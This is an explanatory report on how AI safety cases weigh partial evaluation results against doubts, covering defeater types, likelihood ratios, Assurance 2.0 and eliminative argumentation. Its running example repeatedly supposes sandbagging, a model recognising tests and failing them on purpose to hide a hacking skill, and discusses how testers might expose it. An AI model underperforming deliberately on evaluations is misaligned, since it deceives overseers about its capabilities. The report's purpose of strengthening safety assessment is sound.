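# Weighing partial evaluation results against undermining evidence in AI safety cases

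## What a safety case is and how its evidence can be undermined

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, aircraft and railways write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to start a reactor. A reviewer checks the argument, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (what would count as safe enough), arguments, evidence, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Under this definition, test reports and a record of good practice are not enough, because someone must still explain why they show that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues place the burden of proof on the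 developer and assume the system is unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe.

The practice began in Britain, where the nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Regulators had previously written detailed rules and checked that operators complied. Now they set a goal and left the operator, who knew the plant best, to show how it met that goal. Other industries followed after disasters. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the first of the official inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British railways adopted safety cases after a fire at King's Cross station and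 a derailment at Clapham, and the high-rise housing sector did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The definition that later writers most often cite comes from a Ministry of Defence standard, 00-56. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still makes an adequate safety case a licence condition for any operation that may affect safety.

It is harder to establish whether safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has measured their effect. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review of the loss, says the background included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which caused no alarm, and the outsourcing of the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5, which produced "a large amount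 of paper".

AI developers took up the idea in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace it to early papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which both appealed to the use of safety cases in older industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks (company policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models), and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has made them a research agenda. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". By November, the company had introduced safety cases as a working process,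 according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, which is similar to a safety case. The blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the report as covering threat models, evidence and mitigations.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases lost their attention to design when they were adapted for AI. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices made from the start, and testing is one step among many. Developers typically begin an AI safety case once the model exists, and they argue that the model did nothing dangerous in tests. This description seems fair, at least for the cases written so far, and it explains why AI safety cases depend so much on the quality of the test evidence.

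### The parts of the argument

Several AI safety cases use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an argument as the rule that connects evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one.

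The claim that a decision-maker cares about is usually too vague for any test to bear on it. So the writer breaks it into sub-claims, and breaks those down in turn, until each piece is specific enough for evidence to support or refute it; *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives this as the reason for the whole tree-like structure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with an example about hacking. It is an inability argument, which means that it tries to show that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Their top-level claim splits into one sub-claim about conventional attacks and another about novel ones. Suppose a developer carries the first of these further down, to a claim that rests on a test:

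| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. |
| Sub-claims | The model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. |
| Side-claim for this step | Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, and there is no other cyber risk. |
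| A leaf claim under the first sub-claim | The model cannot break into a realistically defended company network. |
| Evidence | The model failed every exercise in a set of simulated break-ins. |
| Side-claim for the evidence | The exercises resemble real break-ins, and the testers drew out the best that the model can do. |

A leaf claim is a claim at the bottom of the tree, supported directly by evidence rather than by other claims. A side-claim, which some writers call a warrant, states why the claims or evidence below a claim are enough to establish it. The top step in the table is deductive once its side-claim is written out, because anyone who accepts both sub-claims and the side-claim has to accept the top-level claim. The bottom step, from evidence to leaf claim, can never be deductive. A model that failed every exercise probably lacks the skill, but it could have the skill and still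 fail.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that writers often omit side-claims for brevity, but that a real application would need them in full. Feakins and colleagues criticize the published template from which Barrett and colleagues took their two sub-claims, because it puts evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. An omitted side-claim is still an assumption of the case, but it is harder for a reviewer to find. This is a particular problem in AI, where the side-claim about the evidence is usually the weakest part of the argument.

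### Why evaluation results are partial

Partial evidence is a result that supports a claim for only some of the tasks, conditions or behaviours that the claim covers. Almost every evaluation of an AI model yields partial evidence. Lee and colleagues contrast this with classical engineering, where a system follows a precise specification and the same input produces the same output. Developers discover a large language model's abilities by experimenting with it after training, rather than specifying them in advance.

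The most obvious limit is the choice of tasks. A set of simulated break-ins covers only some kinds of intrusion, and there is no complete list of kinds to sample from. The tasks are also proxies, because testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital's network and have to build an imitation. CAE has a standard step for this, called substitution, which Barrett and colleagues describe as converting "something measured" into "something useful". The conversion is risky because an imitation network may be harder or easier to break into than a real one in ways its builders did not notice.

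Evaluation results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. A model's performance varies with the wording of the prompt, the tools on offer, the time allowed and any extra training, so it may fail a test because the testers elicited its abilities poorly. Buhl and colleagues address this by building a margin into their sketch of a safety case. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and it requires a new safety case once progress has used up the margin. This is sensible, but the size of the margin depends on a forecast that also needs evidence.

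Deployment also differs from testing. Users hold long conversations, connect the model to other software and rephrase a request until it works. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal counts may not reveal how a model behaves in real-world situations. The second International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the passage.

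A partial result can fully support a narrow claim, such as that the model fails these exercises with these tools. The problem arises when the claim is broader than the test. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording doubts about safety cases, gives a mismatch in scope between the evidence and the claim as one example of why a reviewer would record a doubt.

### Three ways to attack one test result

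The philosopher John Pollock used the term "defeater" for new information that undermines a previously reasonable argument. *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to conclude that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence against that conclusion. So is the word of Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white, even though ornithologists can be wrong. If Simon, a reliable friend, then says that Herbert is incompetent, he removes the reason for relying on Herbert's remark, without denying that Herbert made it or giving any reason to think it false. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it undermines the step from the evidence to the conclusion without disputing either one.

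A third kind attacks the evidence itself. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein took this kind from the logician Henry Prakken and applied all three to safety arguments in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They illustrate the three kinds with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false. If his parents were foreigners with no settled status there, his birth in Bermuda no longer shows that he is British, though he may have become British some other way. If he was born in London, the premise is false. For software tests, they suggest that typical doubts of this last kind are that the method for deciding whether a test passed is faulty, or that the results belong to a different version of the system.

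All three kinds of defeater can apply to the single test result in the hacking example, where the model failed every simulated break-in. An outside tester might get the same model to break into a realistically defended network, which would rebut the leaf claim regardless of the exercise results. Or investigators might find signs that the model recognised the exercises as tests and failed them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The log would still be accurate, but the failures would no longer be a good reason to think that the model lacks the skill. This is an undercutting defeater, and OpenAI's September guidelines include an instruction for developers to track whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Finally, someone might discover that the scoring script had marked successful break-ins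 as failures, in which case the developer never had the evidence it thought it had.

An undercutting defeater damages a safety case by removing the support for a leaf claim, even if the claim is true. It gives no reason to think that the model is dangerous, but it does not need to, because the system counts as unsafe until the argument for its safety succeeds. For the same reason, a developer cannot answer the defeater by saying that nobody has shown any harm, though that would be a fair reply in many other settings.

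The kind of defeater depends partly on how the evidence is worded. If the developer writes "the model failed the exercises", sandbagging undercuts the step from that evidence to the leaf claim. If it writes "the model was unable to do the exercises", sandbagging makes the evidence itself false. The first wording is better because it reports only what the testers saw. The kind of defeater can also depend on the claim being considered. Barrett and colleagues imagine a successful drill for taking a dangerous system offline, with a side-claim that the drill was representative of real conditions. Evidence then emerges that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. This evidence rebuts the side-claim. It is also an undercutting defeater for the claim one level up, that staff can take the system offline in time, because the drill no longer supports that claim.

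Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* reserves "undermining" for attacks on a premise, and both Goodenough and colleagues and Barrett and colleagues follow this usage. The broader everyday sense is more useful for the general problem, so from here on "undermining evidence" means any evidence that gives reason to doubt a claim, a test result or the step between them. This report calls an attack on a premise an "evidence defeater". "Defeater" alone means a specific doubt that someone has recorded against a particular part of a safety case. "Rebutting" keeps Pollock's sense, in which any reason to deny the claim is enough. Goodenough and colleagues use the word more strictly, requiring that the claim be necessarily false.

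### Likelihood ratios

Sorting a doubt by kind does not settle how much damage it does. The simplest tool for that is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E,

likelihood ratio = P(E if C is true) ÷ P(E if C is false).

A safety case might include the leaf claim that the model cannot break into a realistically defended network, with the evidence that it failed every exercise. Suppose that a model without the skill would fail them all with probability 0.9, since it might get lucky on an easy one, and that a model with the skill would fail them all with probability 0.1, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds of the claim after the test are 9 times the odds before it. The same evidence should move someone who started at even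 odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and someone who started at 1 to 9, or 10%, to even odds. Barrett and colleagues warn about the reverse case, in which the test adds little and confidence is high afterward only because it was high before.

Suppose there are now signs of sandbagging. A skilled model that may be hiding its skill is more likely to fail everything, so the probability of that result might rise from 0.1 to 0.45. The ratio would then drop from 9 to 2, and the person who began at even odds should be about 67% confident instead of 90%. If a skilled model were certain to imitate an unskilled one perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the test would carry no information. A faulty scoring script has the same effect, because it makes the log look the same whatever the model did. Undercutting defeaters and evidence defeaters therefore both pull a favourable ratio towards 1. Rebutting evidence has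 its own ratio, below 1, and directly lowers confidence in the claim. Figures like 0.45 are hard to defend because there is rarely any data for them.

### The problem and four answers to it

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model will usually have partial results and a list of doubts about them. Further work will refute some of the doubts and changes to the system will remove others, but some, called residual doubts, will remain when the developer has to decide. The developer must then judge how much confidence in the top-level claim (the degree of belief in its truth) the results and doubts together justify. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) sorts the available methods into qualitative and quantitative ones, but this split is too coarse because one of the main proposals produces a number that is not a probability. This report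 distinguishes four views instead.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out the strictest view of unresolved doubts, for the safety-case method called Assurance 2.0. Under this view, a case is unfinished until the developer has resolved every doubt in it or explicitly accepted the doubts that remain as suitably minor risks. Goodenough and colleagues would instead have the developer list the reasons for doubt and measure confidence by how many it has eliminated. Others treat confidence as a probability, which they estimate for each lowest-level claim and then calculate upwards through the argument to the top claim. Under the last view, experts read the whole case, including the doubts, and judge without a formula whether it is good enough.

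## The view that every doubt must be resolved

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked since the 1970s and 1980s on software that must not fail, Bloomfield on protection systems for nuclear reactors and Rushby on mathematical proofs that programs are correct. They introduced their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later built a tool to support it, Clarissa, with the aerospace company Honeywell and others. They write about "assurance cases", which can concern security and other properties as well as safety, but the method applies unchanged to safety cases.

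*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets a standard of indefeasible confidence, an idea from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible when it is so well supported, and its developers have answered all reasonable objections so thoroughly, that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This does not require certainty, since some doubts may remain if the developers have examined them and concluded that they would not change the decision. Two developers might both be 95% confident that a model is safe, but one who has never checked the scoring script does not have indefeasible confidence, while one who has checked it and everything else anyone thought to question is much closer to it. Unlike a percentage, the standard also determines when developers can stop working on a case.

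### Deductive steps and uncertain evidence

Many safety arguments contain steps in which the sub-claims make the claim above them likely but do not guarantee it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call these steps inductive and want developers to replace them with deductive ones wherever possible. They argue that such a step is either a fallacy or missing a sub-claim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. To make the step deductive, the developer has to write down what is missing, as a side-claim or another sub-claim. In the hacking example, a reviewer who thinks the model might also leak its users' passwords can then dispute the side-claim that there is no other cyber risk.

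This style of argument is called natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name as a criticism, because everyday arguments rarely work this way, but Bloomfield and Rushby say they adopt it "with pride". They allow exceptions for steps that nobody can credibly make deductive.

Once the steps are deductive, the remaining uncertainty should lie in the evidence. People can accept a deductive step by understanding it, but they need observations of the world to know what a test shows. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate a claim about something measured from the claim about something useful that a developer infers from it. Their 2022 report illustrates the difference with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because the sample included only planes that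 had survived, these measurements showed that a plane could take many hits to the fuselage and still get home, not that the fuselage needed armour most. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the areas where returning planes had fewer holes.

For the simulated break-ins, the measured claim is that the model failed every exercise, and the useful claim is that it cannot break into a realistically defended network. Bloomfield and Rushby judge the step from the first to the second with confirmation measures, which score how strongly evidence supports a claim. I. J. Good's measure, for example, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Developers may apply the measures informally, but the useful claim counts as true in the rest of the argument only once its support crosses some threshold.

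Suppose the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 5. The failed exercises had a ratio of 9, so the leaf claim counts as true. When signs of sandbagging lower the ratio to 2, the leaf claim loses that status completely, although the test still provides some information. The result depends heavily on the threshold, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify one, presumably because the right threshold depends on the use.

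Partial evidence needs particular care when a claim has several parts. If we learn that a card drawn from a pack is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4, but the probability that it is red is still 1/2. Evidence can therefore strongly support a compound claim without supporting one of its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by requiring support for every part. If a developer claims that a model cannot break into networks whether or not it has specialist tools, tests without the tools are not enough.

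I think it is too optimistic to say that all the uncertainty ends up in the evidence.

A step that divides safety into a list of hazards is deductive only if the list is complete, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know that it is. They say such a step establishes only that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. That is reassuring for a type of aircraft with decades of accident reports, but much less so for a new kind of AI model.

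### What happens to a defeater

In Clarissa, the argument is a diagram, and the tool treats every step as good until someone attaches a doubt, called a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues let people attach defeaters to claims, steps, pieces of evidence or other defeaters. A defeater can start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone later investigates it, makes it more precise, and builds a small argument beneath it, called a subcase, to show whether it is correct.

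If the subcase shows that the doubt is mistaken, the defeater is refuted and the original argument stands unchanged, though the developer can keep the exchange as a note for later reviewers with the same worry. If the subcase shows that the doubt is correct, the defeater is sustained, and the developer has to change the argument, the system or both. The only other option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

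Until a defeater is resolved, it affects the claims above it in a way that depends on its type. Each claim has the value true, false or unsupported, where unsupported means that the case has not established it either way. An exploratory defeater, such as "the model may have recognised the exercises as tests", raises a concern that need not contradict its target. An exact defeater, such as "the model can break into a realistically defended network", is the negation of its target.

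| Status of the defeater | Claim affected by an exploratory defeater | Claim targeted by an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained (its own claim is true) | Unsupported | False |
| Not settled (its own claim is unsupported) | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Refuted (its own claim is false) | Same as without the defeater | True |

A sustained exploratory defeater makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because the defeater may only undercut the evidence for the claim, as sandbagging does. Eliminative argumentation is based on the bottom right cell, where refuting the negation of a claim establishes the claim.

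The middle row is severe because a reviewer's one-line worry weakens a case as much as a proven flaw until someone investigates it. Bloomfield and colleagues intend this, since they expect defeaters to be short-lived and use the three values to find the contested parts of a case rather than to decide who is right.

A claim is true only if its side-claim and all its sub-claims are true, and if any of them is unsupported, so is the claim. In the hacking example, an unsettled doubt about sandbagging makes the leaf claim about break-ins unsupported. This makes the sub-claim about conventional attacks unsupported, which in turn makes the top-level claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk unsupported, even if the other sub-claim, about novel attacks, is true.

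A false leaf claim makes the claims above it unsupported, but not necessarily false. Suppose an outside tester gets the model to break into a real network, disproving the leaf claim that it lacks this skill. Even if deployment is safe whenever the model lacks the skill, it does not follow that deployment is unsafe when the model has it, because safeguards might stop anyone from using it. That inference would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. When the burden of proof is on the developer, a false or unsupported top-level claim is enough to block deployment, but the developer can still try to support an unsupported one with a different argument.

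### Defeating a defeater

A doubt that could be correct for several reasons is refuted only when all of those reasons fail. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A defeater is that these checks are not enough, since any of the three might work now and fail soon. The bulb turns out to be a long-lasting LED, which refutes the worry about it. But nobody has checked how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the defeater remains unsettled and the claim about the light remains unsupported.

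When a defeater is fully refuted, the claim it attacked recovers its earlier value, which argumentation theorists call reinstatement. A further defeater can undo the recovery. The failed break-in exercises could lead to three levels of dispute:

- **Leaf claim:** The model cannot break into a realistically defended network. The evidence is that it failed every exercise.
- **Defeater 1,** an exploratory defeater of the step from that evidence to the leaf claim: The model failed the exercises on purpose.
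- **Defeater 2,** an exact defeater of defeater 1: The model did not fail the exercises on purpose. The evidence is that testers trained it to succeed at them and it still failed.
- **Defeater 3,** an exploratory defeater of the step from the training result to defeater 2: The training was too weak to bring out a hidden skill.

| Event | Defeater 3 | Defeater 2 | Defeater 1 | Leaf claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
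| The developer reports the failed exercises | | | | True |
| A reviewer records defeater 1 | | | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The testers train the model, and it still fails | | True | False | True |
| A reviewer records defeater 3 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The testers refute defeater 3 | False | True | False | True |

To refute defeater 3, the testers might take another model known to have the skill, teach it to hide the skill, and show that the same training brings it back. If the skill did not come back, defeater 3 would be sustained and the leaf claim would stay unsupported. That result would show only that the testers had no reliable way to find out whether the original model was hiding the skill.

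This works only if defeater 2 is exact. If the developer had replied only that the signs of deliberate failure were ambiguous, defeater 1 would be unsupported under the rules in the first table, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the leaf claim. In everyday reasoning, as in the swan example, Simon's remark that Herbert is an incompetent ornithologist is enough for someone to believe again that all swans are white, but Assurance 2.0 would require the developer to show that Herbert was wrong.

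Bloomfield and Rushby also considered abstract argumentation, a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In a common version, an argument is accepted if every argument attacking it is rejected, and rejected if at least one attacker is accepted. While defeater 3 is unanswered, it is accepted, so defeater 2 is rejected, defeater 1 is accepted and the leaf claim is rejected. Applying the theory here therefore means accepting that the model failed on purpose, which nobody has shown. Bloomfield and Rushby found no direct use for the theory because they want developers to resolve conflicts rather than draw conclusions while conflicts remain.

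### Why support elsewhere cannot repair a broken step

The best reason to be this strict is that the parts of a safety argument usually serve different purposes. Suppose a developer has a thousand good test results on conventional cyberattacks and one doubtful result on novel attacks. Another thousand good results on conventional attacks would make the safety case look stronger, but would not make a novel attack any less likely to succeed. Averaging the two parts could hide this weakness. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater overrides all other support for the claim it affects, so the weakness remains visible in the overall conclusion.

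Barrett and colleagues apply this to a published safety case template, which includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. The template records a defeater about whether detection would be that fast. Evidence that the monitoring eventually catches every attack would not resolve this doubt, because the claim is about speed. If the doubt is significant and the developer can neither eliminate nor mitigate it, the case has failed to establish its top-level claim. The template does not specify what should be done about this defeater.

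The reasoning is less convincing when two arguments independently support the same claim. A developer might argue that deployment is safe because the model lacks the skill to cause harm, and also because safeguards would stop anyone from using that skill if the model had it. Bloomfield and colleagues require both arguments to succeed, even though either would be enough, because a developer could otherwise complete one and leave the other empty. A doubt about the model's skill would then leave the top-level claim unsupported, however good the safeguards were. The developer could presumably fix this by deleting the argument about skill. It seems wrong for a case to get a better verdict by containing less evidence when the system hasn't changed.

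### Whether any frontier AI case could pass

The main objection is that no safety case for a frontier AI model could meet this standard, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own work provides much of the support for it. Justified confidence, they write, requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them. Testing cannot replace this understanding. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for the same number again is only about 50%. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers need far less testing because they know the design. If an engineer is already 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, they can expect it to run without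 a critical failure for about a further ten times as long as the test lasted.

AI developers have little knowledge of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider near-complete understanding of AI components infeasible. They also consider red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, too weak to support claims of very low risk.

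If they are right, every honest safety case for a frontier model will have an unsupported top-level claim. A developer that has refuted 38 of 40 recorded defeaters will get the same verdict as one that has refuted none. A developer that never looked for defeaters could even get "true", until a competent reviewer examined the case. A regulator could not use the verdict to choose between two models, or to tell whether a year of safety work had improved a case. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise the danger that a developer will not look hard enough for defeaters. They say in the 2022 report, when discussing the Boeing 737 Max crashes, that their methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

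In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) respond to the larger problem by changing what the safety case is about. They complain that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and want it to move back. A developer can surround an AI component with simpler, conventionally engineered parts that check its behaviour, and then make the strict argument mainly about those parts. For example, a drone can carry a highly reliable monitor that takes over when the main system tries to leave its permitted flight area, so the developer doesn't have to show that the main system is always right.

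This is a good answer for a drone, because its position is easy to measure and the limits are easy to state. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model that writes code. A monitor that decides whether a program is an attack or a legitimate security test needs much of the model's understanding, so it will probably be another AI system with the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, whose guards may need AI to see other vehicles. The reply therefore defends the standard for some uses of AI, but most of the objection still applies to the general-purpose models that frontier safety cases are usually about.

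Bloomfield and Rushby also accept weaker cases for less critical systems, as aviation does. The DO-178C standard for aircraft software calls for both high-level and low-level requirements at its three strictest levels, and only high-level ones at the next level down. Bloomfield and Rushby also use probabilities to compare the strength of cases. Strictly, these probabilities apply only to cases that have already passed the logical test, but Bloomfield and colleagues allow rough calculations on unfinished cases to show where more work is needed. If two frontier cases both fail, a reviewer can compare the diagrams to see which claims each developer has yet to establish, but the logical rules do not determine which failure is worse.

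## The view that confidence comes from eliminating doubts

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that someone has eliminated reasons to doubt it. A successful test adds confidence only when the developer can say which doubt it removes. A developer that has refuted 38 of 40 doubts has surely achieved more than one that has refuted none, and they propose a way to measure the difference, which they later named eliminative argumentation.

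On this view, a level of confidence is written as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated. The doubts can be rebutting, undercutting or evidence defeaters.

### Baconian probability

Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that people who generalise by listing positive instances draw conclusions from too few facts. He thought that a generalisation gains support from the variety of circumstances in which it holds. L. Jonathan Cohen, a twentieth-century philosopher, turned this idea into a system for grading evidence. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains the system with an experiment on bees. Karl von Frisch tested whether bees can tell colours apart by putting sugar on blue cardboard and watching whether they came back to it. He also varied the shape and smell of the food source, in case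 the bees were using those instead. Repeating the first trial a hundred times would not have raised the evidence's grade, because the bees might have followed the smell every time.

Cohen's Baconian probability runs from no doubts eliminated to all identified doubts eliminated. A score of 0|6 means that nobody has yet eliminated any of the six identified doubts about a claim, not that the claim is false. A score of 2|4 differs from 1|2 because it leaves two doubts remaining rather than one.

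Goodenough and colleagues compare this scale with ordinary probability, using a program made of four blocks of code. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that makes it fail whenever it runs. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. After one test runs three of the four blocks without a failure, the probability rises to 99.9%, while the Baconian score rises from 0|4 to 3|4. They find the change in the score more informative because it shows what the test achieved. A developer can also calculate the Baconian score without knowing the error rate, which is usually unknown for a new AI model. But a score of 3|4 alone doesn't show that the program was almost certainly free of such errors before the test.

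### Six doubts about one evaluation

In the hacking example, a developer might list these doubts about the log of failed exercises and the claim it supports, that the model cannot break into a realistically defended network:

| Doubt | Kind of defeater | What the developer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts can get the model to break into such a network | Rebutting | Asked outside experts to try for a month, without success | Eliminated |
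| The scoring script marked successful break-ins as failures | Evidence | Read every log by hand | Eliminated |
| The log comes from an earlier version of the model | Evidence | Checked the version number | Eliminated |
| The testers gave the model poor prompts or tools | Undercutting | Had specialists improve both, and the model still failed | Eliminated |
| The exercises are harder than real break-ins | Undercutting | Nothing yet | Remains |
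| The model failed on purpose | Undercutting | Read the model's written reasoning, which was ambiguous | Remains |

The score is 4|6. Goodenough and colleagues reach the same score for a claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Their two remaining doubts are that the trial users were not typical and that the conditions of use were not typical. They count only the most specific doubts, so a general doubt that the log is wrong no longer counts once the developer splits it into separate doubts about the script and the version. The developer stops adding doubts when no others seem credible.

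To score a claim higher in the tree, the developer pools the doubts about its sub-claims, counts any shared doubt once, and adds the doubts about the inference from the sub-claims to the claim. Suppose the sub-claim about conventional attacks inherits the 4|6 score, the one about novel attacks scores 3|5, and one doubt remains open about whether these two kinds of attack cover all cyber risk. The top-level claim then scores 7|12. If deliberate failure is one of the open doubts about both sub-claims, the score is 7|11, which looks slightly better even though a single doubt now threatens both halves of the argument.

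When a doubt turns out to be correct, one remedy is to narrow the claim. A company whose product fails in the cold can claim that it is reliable above freezing. In the hacking example, the developer could claim only that the model cannot break into networks like those in the exercises. The doubt about realism then applies one level above the leaf claim, where someone must show that real targets resemble those networks. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) also allows the developer to accept the problem and the reduced confidence.

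### Problems with counting

The score gives every doubt the same weight. It would still be 4|6 if the developer had ruled out deliberate failure, which may be impossible, but never checked the version number, which takes minutes. A developer that wants a better score therefore has a reason to clear the easy doubts first. Graydon's more extreme example pairs the doubt that the tests used the wrong version of the software with the doubt that random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was typing it.

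Goodenough and colleagues conceded in 2012 that the number should reflect how likely or important each doubt is. In later work, which Graydon quotes, they argued that such weights are not essential because developers would not pad a case with trivial doubts, just as they would not pad it with far-fetched hazards. This reply deals with the memory errors, but the doubts in the table differ greatly in importance even though all of them are worth listing.

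Cohen had already considered grading a hypothesis by the number of tests it had passed, but rejected the idea, partly because some variables matter more than others. Whether birds are mating, for instance, probably affects their plumage more than the temperature does. Instead, he ordered the tests by the importance of their variables, starting with the most important, and made each test include the variations in all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes test 4 has then also passed tests 1 to 3, so it has better support than one that fails at test 4, although nobody can say how much better. Goodenough and colleagues kept Cohen's notation but dropped the ordering. Graydon concludes that their number needs a different name, and that one argument could score higher than another despite having weaker support.

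The score also depends on how finely people divide the doubts. The single test of the four-block program scores 3|4 if the developer lists one doubt for each block, but 1|2 if it lists one for each of the two routes through the program. In the hacking example, splitting the doubt about the scoring script into 20, one for each exercise, would change the score from 4|6 to 23|25. Goodenough and colleagues reply that the number of remaining doubts matters more than the total, and two remain either way. That number stays the same when the developer divides doubts it has already eliminated, but it rises when someone divides a remaining one. Splitting the doubt about realism into separate doubts about the size of the network, its defences and the staff watching it would leave four.

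Finally, the score gets worse when reviewers look harder. If a reviewer finds four more doubts, 4|6 becomes 4|10, although the model is no more dangerous. A developer that thought of only two doubts and eliminated both has a perfect 2|2. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always find more doubts, but point out that new information can reopen any safety case and that in practice people stop when they have considered enough. They could add that 4|10 is the more accurate score, since the four extra doubts applied all along. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that a reader can learn little from a score without knowing who searched for doubts and how hard.

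Duan and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon describes, try to give developers credit for searching for doubts. They treat eliminating 8 out of 10 doubts as better than eliminating 4 out of 5, because the developer has found and eliminated more. But this also rewards padding, since a developer who has eliminated 4 out of 5 could reach 8 out of 9 by adding four trivial doubts and refuting them.

Counting eliminated doubts is safest for tracking one case over time. If a developer eliminates a fifth doubt from the table and nobody finds a new one, the case is stronger, however much each doubt matters. For comparing two models, reading the two lists of remaining doubts is better than comparing counts. In 2016 Graydon knew of no study showing that the scores were useful in practice.

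### Whether refuting a doubt raises confidence

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether confidence returns to its earlier level or rises above it when a developer refutes a reviewer's doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues say that refutation "annuls" the doubt and leaves the original case "unscathed", which suggests that confidence should only return to its earlier level. A good argument for this is that if refuting a doubt always raised confidence, a developer could become as confident as it liked by inventing foolish doubts and refuting them.

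On the other hand, a case that has survived capable critics has passed a test that a bad case would probably have failed. Eliminative argumentation seems to support this answer, since eliminating doubts is its only source of confidence, but its scores support it less clearly. A new doubt changes a score of 4|6 to 4|7, and refuting that doubt changes it to 5|7. The developer has eliminated one more doubt, but two still remain.

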